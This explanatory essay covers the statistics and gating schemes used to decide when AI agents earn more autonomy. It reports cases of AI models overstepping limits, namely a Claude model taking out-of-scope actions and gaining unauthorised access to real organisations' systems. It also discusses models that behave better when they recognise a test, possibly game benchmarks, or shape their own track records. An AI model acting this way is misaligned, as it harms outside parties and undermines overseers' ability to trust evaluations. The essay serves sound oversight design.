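If authority is recalculated constantly, an agent might gain and lose permission many times in a day when a market hovers around the limit of what the evidence covers. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for promotion and demotion. The benefits office already does this, promoting at 4 per cent and demoting at 8, so an agent with a correction rate of 6 per cent stays where it is, whether that is stage 2 or stage 3. The drawback is that an agent can remain at stage 3 with a record that would not have earned it promotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* mentions hysteresis only as an option, and adds that it must not delay a response to a confirmed serious failure. Its experiments did not include hysteresis or a gradual rise from a low starting level.

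### What a good record cannot change

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, examine the ceiling more formally. They write the authority that an agent has at time t as

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B.

The software proposes a set of effects to allow, Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ, and the user fixes a ceiling, B, at the start. The agent gets only the effects that are in both. Its authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only on specified evidence and only within B. Only a new grant from the user can enlarge B.

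Their reason is that an agent often helps produce its own record, for example by writing the tests it passes or keeping the log of its errors. Such evidence can help an office decide how much of B to use, but it is a weak basis for moving B, because the agent benefits from the result. If the benefits office fixes its ceiling at stage 3, even ten years without a correction would not let the agent set its own audit rules.

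Zhang and Zhang prove that no action can exceed the ceiling, B, if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and never underestimates what an action will do. They have built and measured nothing. A high ceiling protects little and a low one interrupts useful work, and they accept that choosing B remains a matter of policy.

Correction rates have another weakness, which is that they count mistakes without regard to how bad they are. The Allowed Autonomy Level scheme that Zheng and colleagues wrote for ExxonMobil deals with severity directly. It has five levels of permission:

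- At A1 a person calls the agent for single tasks.
- At A2 the agent advises.
- At A3 it acts under supervision.
- At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits.
- At A5 it runs operations under policies that people wrote beforehand.

Reviewers start at the highest level that the system's capabilities allow and move down until they can accept the risk. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

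ExxonMobil keeps two AI systems one level of autonomy below what they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data further along, so a person approves the important steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could take actions but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

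Under this scheme, an agent can gain authority without improving. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an organisation that gets better tools for reversing mistakes might then raise an agent from advice to supervised action. If the benefits office found a way to correct a wrongful refusal within a day, stage 3 would become safer with the same agent. The scheme sets no numerical thresholds, and its two examples show how reviewers applied it but not whether they chose the right levels.

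### Gates for coding agents and disaster maps

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes gates between levels of autonomy for agents that write software. The levels run from suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. An agent may hand back edits without approval of each step only if every claim that it has finished a task is either backed by an independent check or flagged as unchecked. For the next level, at which several agents build on each other's work, the paper suggests that at least 95 per cent of completed tasks should have an independent check.

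They measured how far ordinary work falls short of this, using 45 sessions from one developer. Of 322 tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing code, 136 (42 per cent) had a check between the edit and the claim. That figure is a high estimate because their prototype counts a check whether or not the code passed it. So far, they have only proposed the gates and the software to enforce them.

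*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes five gates for disaster-response agents that turn satellite images into maps for rescue teams.

| Gate | Where the agent works | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some of them unanswerable | Stable results over repeated runs, and refusal when the data cannot answer |
| R2 Replay | Archived emergencies | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered at the time |
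| R3 Shadow | Live disasters, with nothing released | Sustained agreement with analysts across types of event |
| R4 Supervised | The emergency service's normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
| R5 Conditional | Low-consequence tasks only | No drift in performance; any drift ends the permission |

R1 uses a stricter measure than average accuracy because a rescue service that sends the same request twice needs to get the same correct map both times. If an agent answers a task correctly in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs would all be correct is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that is right in eight of ten runs is 80 per cent accurate, but its estimated chance of being right in all of five runs is 56/252, or about 22 per cent.

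Angelidis and colleagues found that no agent has formally passed even R1. Of the twelve published benchmark studies they reviewed, one repeated its runs, three included unanswerable tasks, and none tested whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. They concluded that current evidence supports only assistive roles, such as finding images and drafting maps for an analyst to edit.

This result is mainly about the tests. An agent that could pass R1 may already exist. Nobody has yet run an agent through the five gates, and several of the models in those studies, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But a more accurate model will not necessarily pass. In one study, the model that did best on answerable tasks correctly rejected only 17 per cent of the unanswerable ones, while another model rejected 90 per cent.

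### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the benefits agent is back at stage 3 when its supplier replaces the underlying model. The agent keeps its name, tools and permissions, but a different model made the decisions in the office's record. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but make them in different kinds of cases, which an average from the old model cannot show. For example, it might handle pensions better but misread letters from landlords.

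*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* would still treat the record as valid, but no longer applicable, and lists several possible responses. The office could reduce the agent's authority until new evidence arrives, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the original evaluation explicitly covered this kind of change. For instance, tests of the payment system's spending limit can stand because they don't depend on the model, but the agent's correction rate does depend on it and should be measured again from the start. When one of the trading experiments replaced the model, the agent's authority shrank as intended.

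A full reset would take eight weeks, because the office would need four new windows of 200 claims at stage 2. Caseworkers would spend about 133 hours on the approvals, at ten minutes each. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, the agent would spend eight of every thirteen weeks requalifying. The office might then refuse upgrades, even ones that would fix known errors.

Replaying old claims can reduce the work. The office could run the new model on the last 800 claims and compare its decisions with the corrected ones. If they differed on 40, caseworkers would need to study only those 40. The new model could then work in shadow mode while the old one continued at stage 3, if the supplier kept it available. Khan and Kumar K S propose similar comparisons for coding agents, with automatic demotion if an upgrade leads to more unchecked work.

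It is also hard to define what counts as an upgrade. In Weber and Taneja's design, each correction goes into a memory that affects the agent's later answers within hours, so the agent changes slightly over the course of a window. Zhang and Zhang point out that a rule cancelling permission after any change would reject many harmless changes. A rule based only on the agent's list of tools would miss a new model or a corrupted memory.

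They suggest listing in advance the kinds of change after which a permission still holds, and they call the list a transition envelope. The benefits office might let the agent keep its stage after a change to its letter templates, require extra audits after a change to its memory, and return it to stage 2 after a change of model.

### Skills that are safe apart and risky together

A separate gate for each skill can miss dangers that arise when an agent combines skills. Suppose the benefits agent has an excellent record at updating claimants' bank details and deciding small claims. Someone with a forged letter could trick it into changing an account number and then approving a payment to that account. The agent might have fairly passed the gate for each skill, because neither gate tested the two skills together.

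The objection is strong, and the formal work does not answer it. Zhang and Zhang prove that every action stays below the ceiling, but their proof does not cover information that passes from one permitted action to another. Zheng and colleagues partly answer the objection by proposing to assess the whole system. In ExxonMobil's data system, each component agent rated only C3 on the five-point capability scale, but together they rated C4 because they could find a fault, diagnose it and repair it in sequence.

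Before Malik's network agents make a repair, the software also checks whether other work in progress could make a failure worse. If failures rise across all categories, it can return the entire system to giving only advice. These measures suit faults that interact quickly or occur often, but they would do little about a single large fraud or steps taken weeks apart.

Long gaps may be common. Khan and Kumar K S traced files that one coding session had written and another later used, and found a median gap of 8.8 days. A rule limited to handovers within ten minutes identified only 6 of the 24 linked pairs of sessions. Their data come from one developer, but a benefits claim can also stay open for weeks.

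Testing every combination is impractical, since ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The office can instead treat each combination that affects money or permanent records as a skill with its own gate. A ceiling is simpler for the riskiest combinations. Many organisations forbid the same employee from both changing a supplier's bank details and approving payments to that supplier, and the office could apply the same rule to its agent.

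### Where the thresholds come from

A fair criticism of these schemes is that they are otherwise precise but either omit their thresholds or don't justify them. Weber and Taneja define the correction rate exactly but do not say how low it should be. Khan and Kumar K S do not explain how they chose 95 per cent. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages of autonomy and makes progress depend on "demonstrated reliability", but gives no figure for it.

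Angelidis and colleagues deliberately leave the thresholds to the emergency service because the right threshold depends on what a mistake does and who bears it. In the trading experiments, two policies received identical evidence after the market changed. The cautious one allowed proposals of up to $1,000, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Neither result rested on a factual error. But a manager who wants a promotion can choose a lenient threshold, so the office should at least fix it in advance.

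The office can also derive the limit from costs. Suppose an approval takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time, worth $5, and a wrong decision that reaches a claimant does $200 of harm. Checking every decision is worthwhile as long as the correction rate is above 2.5 per cent, because the rate times $200 is then more than $5. By this reckoning the limit of 4 per cent was too lenient. The office promoted its agent at 3 per cent, when each $5 approval was still preventing $6 of harm on average.

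The calculation is rough. It ignores mistakes that caseworkers miss and mistakes that later audits correct, and it depends on the dollar value someone assigns to a family's missed rent. If that value is $2,000 instead of $200, the limit falls to 0.25 per cent, or one mistake in 400 decisions. Each of the office's windows contains only 200 decisions, so an agent exactly at the limit would make no mistakes in most windows, and a somewhat worse agent might do the same.

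## How much error-free operation justifies the next stage?

An error-free record, such as 200 decisions without a mistake, rules out only failure rates above a certain level, and that level depends on the number of decisions.

If an agent fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

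p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce an error-free record this long less than one time in twenty, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means here. It does not mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. The formula also underestimates the possible failure rate when cases are not independent, as when one misread rule causes errors in thousands of claims.

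Suppose other districts have adopted the benefits agent, and it now decides 500 claims a day, every day of the year. The office wants to show that the agent makes a serious error, one that could lose a family its home, in fewer than one claim in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 claims in a row without a serious error, or 60 days. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million, or 16 years.

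A case counts as clean only if someone checked it and would have noticed an error. If auditors check one decision in four, the 60 days become 240. If they also miss 40 per cent of the errors in those cases, as the caseworkers did with the planted mistakes, the office needs 50,000 checked cases, which takes 400 days.

### What one failure does

A single serious error does not have to end the trial, but it makes the trial longer. With k failures in n cases, the upper limit on p is the value at which k or fewer failures would have a 5 per cent chance:

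Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

For a limit of one in 10,000, this gives the following requirements if the office checks every case.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed | Days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 95 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 126 |
| 5 | 105,100 | 210 |
| 10 | 169,600 | 339 |

A trial that allows no errors needs the fewest cases, but it also fails many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. Even at one in 100,000, the chance is 74 per cent. An office that expects its agent to be only somewhat better than the limit should plan a longer trial that allows a few errors.

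### A larger stage needs a longer record

A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but the harm to claimants depends on the number of failures. If the agent has handled n cases without a failure and the next stage will handle 100n, the record is compatible with up to 3/n × 100n = 300 failures. Even with the gate working as designed, the benefits agent could pass its 60-day test, move to a national service with 50,000 claims a day, and make five serious errors a day for the next 60 days.

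Growing in smaller steps reduces this exposure. If the next stage handles only another n cases, an agent with the highest error rate that is plausible given the record would make about three serious errors, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The office could then stop, provided it was still checking for errors. Seven doublings would take the total past 100n, with a chance to stop at each.

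### Failures too rare to test for

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how limited this kind of evidence can be. It considers a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. The average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running together, the average wait would still be 114 years.

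Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They fitted such a model to a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on less than 0.1 per cent after six stages of repair. Under the model, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

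The other is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if a shared flaw makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably miss it. There is good reason to worry about shared flaws in language models. In an experiment reported in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two copies of one model both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

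Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in data from a real command and control system. As testers removed faults, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. The most frequent faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only with another long run without failures.

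These arguments concern how much information a record can contain, so better software does not weaken them. They apply more strongly to a more reliable system, because it produces fewer errors to count. If a supplier replaces the benefits agent's model every three months, each model decides only about 45,000 claims. Even a perfect model could not demonstrate an error rate below about one in 15,000 before it was replaced, so its record could not show that it met a target of one in a million.

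The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They considered three aims, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
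|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. The assumed fleet size is now out of date, as Waymo alone had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. The required mileages still hold because they depend only on the death rate and the chosen confidence.

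The last row of the table matters for the benefits office, because its managers will probably want to know whether the agent is better than the caseworkers. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of cases is

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where λ₀ is the caseworkers' error rate and λ₁ the agent's. The constant 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. If caseworkers make a serious error in one claim in 10,000 and the agent makes 20 per cent fewer, the office needs about 1.24 million cases, or nearly seven years. For ordinary mistakes, which caseworkers might make in one claim in 100, the same improvement would show up in about 12,400 cases, or 25 days. An office can therefore learn quickly whether its agent is more accurate in general and still know very little about its worst errors.

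### Looking at the results every day

The calculations so far assume the office fixes the length of the trial beforehand. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that teams often watch a dashboard instead and launch when the number looks good. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation with a fair coin. The test was meant to wrongly declare the coin unfair 5 per cent of the time, but it did so 16.5 per cent of the time when the tester checked after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses and stopped at the first significant result.

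The benefits office could make the same mistake by extending its trial. Suppose it plans for 30,000 clean cases, finds one error, and decides to go on to 47,400, the table's figure for one error. An agent exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. A second extension, to 63,000 cases, raises it to 9.4 per cent.

Restarting the count after every error is worse. An agent whose true error rate is one in 10,000 will take about 190,000 cases, on average, to complete 30,000 in a row without an error. A manager who waits a little over a year can expect to get the required record from an agent that has not improved.

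Sequential tests solve this by building the repeated looks into the calculation. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945, and the newer "anytime-valid" methods generalise it. In the form that Bhardwaj and colleagues use, the office keeps a running score:

Eₙ = (1 + λ(y₁ − p₀)) × (1 + λ(y₂ − p₀)) × … × (1 + λ(yₙ − p₀)).

- yᵢ is 1 if the agent handled case i without a serious error, and 0 otherwise.
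- p₀ is the success rate that the agent has to beat, here 0.9999.
- λ is the size of a bet that the agent will succeed, between 0 and 1/p₀. The office must choose it before it sees the result.

The office promotes the agent if the score ever reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of promoting an agent that has not beaten p₀. If α is 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If the agent is exactly at p₀, each bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. This holds however often the office checks the score and whenever it stops.

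Wald's test is the special case in which the office tunes λ to a particular alternative. Suppose the office hopes that the agent's true error rate is one in 50,000, a fifth of the limit. The best λ is then about 0.8. Each clean case multiplies the score by about 1.00008, and each serious error divides it by 5. An agent with no serious errors reaches 20 after about 37,400 cases, or 75 days, compared with 60 days for the fixed trial. Each serious error adds about 20,100 cases, or 40 days. Wald's full test also has a lower threshold at which the office rejects the agent, so that a bad one doesn't stay on trial indefinitely.

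As λ approaches its upper limit, an agent with no errors again needs only 30,000 cases, but one error reduces the score almost to zero. This is another form of the rule of three, and it explains why monitoring an error-free run doesn't cause false promotions. They come from restarting or extending the run after an error.

A poor choice of λ makes the test take longer but doesn't make it less safe. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulations, the average time to pass ranged from 14.6 tasks with a good bet to 403.9 with an overly cautious one, while the rate of false passes stayed below 5 per cent. An office that doesn't know which rate to expect can average the scores from several bets and keep the same guarantee.

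The guarantee covers only the promotion decision. Later failures do not cancel a pass, and Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that their software kept a certificate through 340 failures in a row. The office therefore still needs its separate rule for demotion. A pass also doesn't show that the agent stayed within the limit the whole time. An agent that did very well during a few easy months could earn a promotion just before harder claims arrived.

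### Adding what the office already believes

Managers usually want to know how likely the agent is to get through the next stage without a serious error. Answering that takes Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for software that has run without failure. Written for n clean cases, the probability of another t clean cases is

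[(b + n)/(b + n + t)]ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior belief. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they set a to 1 and b to 0, and the formula becomes n/(n + t). After 30,000 clean claims, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean is then only one half, and the chance for the next 3 million is about 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure about the next 30,000, the office would need 570,000 clean claims, which would take just over three years.

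A stronger prior shortens the wait. With a = 1, b acts as a number of clean cases that the office credits to the agent in advance, so setting b to 540,000 gives the same 95 per cent after only 60 days. But the office has then observed only 30,000 of the 570,000 cases and assumed the rest. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. If its owners can test it for only a thousand hours, they have to believe that it meets this target before they begin.

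Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, try to make the prior easier to defend. Assessors state only one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. To be 95 per cent confident that the next period will be free of accidents, they need a prior of:

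- 82 per cent if the next period involves as much operation as the past;
- 92 per cent if it involves five times as much;
- about 95 per cent if it involves a hundred times as much.

For the hundredfold expansion, the clean record gives the assessors almost no more confidence than they already had. The method is most useful for small steps, where an operator can use it to estimate how much more driving the record supports. A growing fleet reaches that limit sooner. With the 92 per cent prior, a year of clean driving by a fixed fleet supports five more years, but if the fleet has grown steadily from nothing and keeps growing, it supports only about another year and a half.

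A prior of 82 per cent might be reasonable for a simple machine in a closed factory. It is hard to justify for a benefits agent built on a language model, which almost certainly makes some serious errors. Bishop and colleagues accept that ordinary driverless cars don't fit the assumption either, and suggest using a prior about a very low accident rate for them instead. This can reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, but only if assessors are already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

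A supplier can pass any Bayesian test by claiming enough confidence at the start. Bayesians can reply that people who approve a system after a short trial are relying on a prior anyway, and that writing it down lets others challenge it. The supplier's history is one possible source of evidence for the prior. If the supplier has replaced the model four times without trouble, and the office had no earlier opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a 5/6 chance that the fifth replacement will go well. That is encouraging, but far too weak to support a claim of one error in a million.

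Adding more data from an earlier stage can also stop helping. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a driverless car had completed 200 clean test scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from its old setting raised confidence in the car only from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent. Confidence then levelled off at a point that depended on the old record, the assessors' prior beliefs and the safety target.

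### What can stand in for more cases

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which developers need confidence that a car is safe before they deploy it, but only large-scale deployment can settle how safe it is. An office in the same position can look for evidence other than a long error-free record, though each kind adds its own assumption.

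Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose one wrong decision in 100 is serious. The office could then show that serious errors occur in fewer than one claim in a million by showing that wrong decisions of any kind occur in fewer than one in 10,000. That takes 60 days instead of 16 years. This assumes that the share of wrong decisions that are serious stays the same. If the share is one in ten, the same record shows only that serious errors occur in fewer than one claim in 100,000. The share may well change as the agent improves, because developers tend to fix the mistakes they see most often. Bishop and colleagues regard the link between such indicators and actual accidents as a major open question for driverless cars.

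The definition of a near miss also has to stay fixed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers a taxiing system that should switch off its machine-learned perception when it strays too far from its intended position. If operators later raise that limit, they should still count failures against the original one, because otherwise the record could look steady while the risk rises.

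Another option is to limit the harm that any one error can do. If the next stage could bring 300 errors, a $200 cap on each payment the agent approves limits the loss from wrong payments to $60,000, compared with $6 million under a $20,000 cap. This approach relies on the cap always working and covering the harm that matters. Engineers can enforce a payment cap with a few lines of ordinary code and verify them thoroughly. But the cap doesn't limit the harm when the agent wrongly refuses a tenant $200 and the tenant is then evicted.

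For driverless cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends separate safety systems that do not use machine learning, because conventional checks can justify stronger prior confidence in them. Bishop and colleagues, however, argue that nobody can measure how well a safety monitor works without knowing which car it is monitoring, so adding one doesn't reduce the driving needed to prove the whole system safe. Their objection has less force for a payment cap, which applies the same way whatever the agent does.

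Deliberately hard tests can provide more evidence per case. Suppose all of the agent's serious errors occur in disputed tenancies, which make up 1 per cent of claims. If the agent handles 300 disputed tenancies without a serious error, its error rate among them is below 1 per cent, and its rate over all claims is below one in 10,000. It would take 30,000 ordinary claims to show the same thing. This assumes that the testers know where the errors occur. Their tests would miss a serious error in routine pension claims.

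Engineers can often test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of load, because failures come from particular combinations of events. An agent that handles a 40-page dispute correctly may still misread a one-line letter. Auditors can search for such cases, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends sequential tests to let them choose each new case based on earlier results. They can also run old claims through the agent much faster than new ones arrive, but someone has to know the right answer to each.

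A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Practice varies between industries. Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation regulators require developers to show that they followed high-quality practices, but not to demonstrate statistically that the software is safe. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for an argument with two "legs", one about how well the developers built the system and one based on independent checks, including statistical testing.

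The added assumption is that the argument is sound. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be. Strigini (2025) shows that even a modest doubt can account for most of the risk. If 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models had an accident rate of one in 10 million flights, but 10 per cent had a rate of one in 100, a passenger on a new model would face a risk of about one in 1,000.

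By the same arithmetic, a short clean record is most useful when a flaw in the safety case would mean frequent errors. Suppose the benefits office has a safety case for an error rate of one in a million, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the case is flawed and the true rate is one in 1,000. Its overall risk is then about one in 10,000. After 3,000 clean claims, or six days of fully checked work, the chance that the safety case is flawed falls to about 0.6 per cent, and the overall risk to about one in 150,000. But if a flawed case would mean an error rate of one in 10,000, the same six days would lower the chance of a flaw only from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

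## When does a good record at one stage fail to predict the next?

A clean record at one stage helps predict behaviour at the next only if the later cases resemble the earlier ones, and promotion usually makes them differ in some way. The agent may meet kinds of cases it has never handled, or lose the people who used to correct its mistakes. It may also have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, or have supplied part of the record itself. Collecting more cases of the old kind does little to solve these problems.

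### New kinds of case

Suppose the benefits agent gets one undisputed claim in 1,000 wrong and one disputed claim in 25. If 5 per cent of small claims are disputed, its error rate on small claims is about 0.3 per cent. If 40 per cent of large claims are disputed, the same agent will get about 1.7 per cent of those wrong. The office can predict this increase if it records the two error rates separately and knows how many large claims are disputed. It cannot predict the agent's error rate on kinds of claim that are missing from the record.

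A promotion can also create new kinds of cases. Fraudsters gain little by deceiving an agent that only drafts decisions, so its record at that stage will contain few attempts at fraud. Once it can approve payments, they have a reason to study it.

The most capable AI models can do well on some tasks and badly on others. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation tasks. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

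The same gap can appear within one model. In June, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had solved software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Its coding record would be the wrong evidence for letting it choose a laboratory's research directions.

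### Errors that caseworkers caught

Suppose that at stage 2 the agent gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong and caseworkers catch three in five of those, so claimants receive wrong decisions 2 per cent of the time. An office that judges the agent by complaints and appeals is measuring the agent and the caseworkers together. At stage 3, when caseworkers no longer catch these errors, the rate rises to 5 per cent, although the agent has not changed. The office can measure the agent separately by keeping its original decision alongside the corrected one.

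Corrections made partway through a claim are harder to adjust for when predicting how the agent will perform alone. Suppose a claim takes five steps, and the agent gets each one wrong 2 per cent of the time when it starts from correct information. If caseworkers check every step, they fix a wrong income figure before the agent uses it to calculate rent support. Without those checks, about 9.6 per cent of claims would contain at least one error, and an early error could make every later step wrong. To measure the effect, the office would need to let the agent complete whole claims uncorrected, at first without acting on the results.

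### When a system recognises a test

If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise are evidence about its real work. Suppose the benefits agent mishandles one real claim in 100 but never mishandles a claim that it recognises as planted. If it recognises 99 per cent of 3,000 planted claims, only the other 30 test how it handles real ones, and it has a 74 per cent chance of a perfect score. After a perfect score, an office that counted all 3,000 would conclude that the error rate was below one in 1,000. Training on many tests could produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive, by making the agent especially careful with cases that look like tests.

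An incident in 2026 shows how hard this question is to settle. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate for this exercise could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent.

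XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Either would produce fewer bad runs, but only better training would give much reason to expect good behaviour outside a test.

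A system can also mistake real work for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. On the most charitable reading, the models did nothing that would have been harmful in the simulation described to them. But a deployed agent will sometimes have wrong information about whether its actions are real, so it needs to be careful whether or not it believes they are.

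The most direct way to measure the effect is to give a system matched cases, some with signs of a test and some without. The benefits office could compare the agent's error rates on 1,000 planted claims and 1,000 audited real ones of similar difficulty. If the agent got 1 per cent of the planted claims wrong and 4 per cent of the real ones, the office would know that its tests understated the agent's error rate. This works for ordinary mistakes, but misconduct that occurs once in 100,000 claims would probably not appear in either group.

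Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that it is also hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks companies use to measure good behaviour.

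### Evidence that rests on inability

When evidence about a system's behaviour is doubtful, assessors can rely on evidence of what the system cannot do. Anthropic's August report uses both kinds of evidence to assess misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The second argument depends on the record of earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

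Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

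The reviewers described their review as fairly lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

If a system has behaved well only because it lacked the ability to misbehave, its record stops being good evidence as it becomes more capable. Suppose the benefits agent has never forged a document because it cannot produce a convincing one. Its record on forgery will be perfect until an upgrade gives it that ability, and the office won't be able to see the change in the record. If the agent had a clean record because it reliably avoids forgery, that record might survive the upgrade. The office cannot tell from the record alone which explanation is right.

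Evidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability is still valuable, because that inability protects people even if the system has bad aims. But getting this evidence requires tests that can find the limit of what a system can do, and models are becoming too capable for those tests. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

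Kinniment and colleagues measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% success rate on it. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows roughly tenfold a year.

Suppose a safety argument holds only while no model can complete projects that take an expert 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the trend continues, models will complete such projects 50 per cent of the time in about nine months. The argument would fail before then, because a model that succeeds one time in ten can already do some harm.

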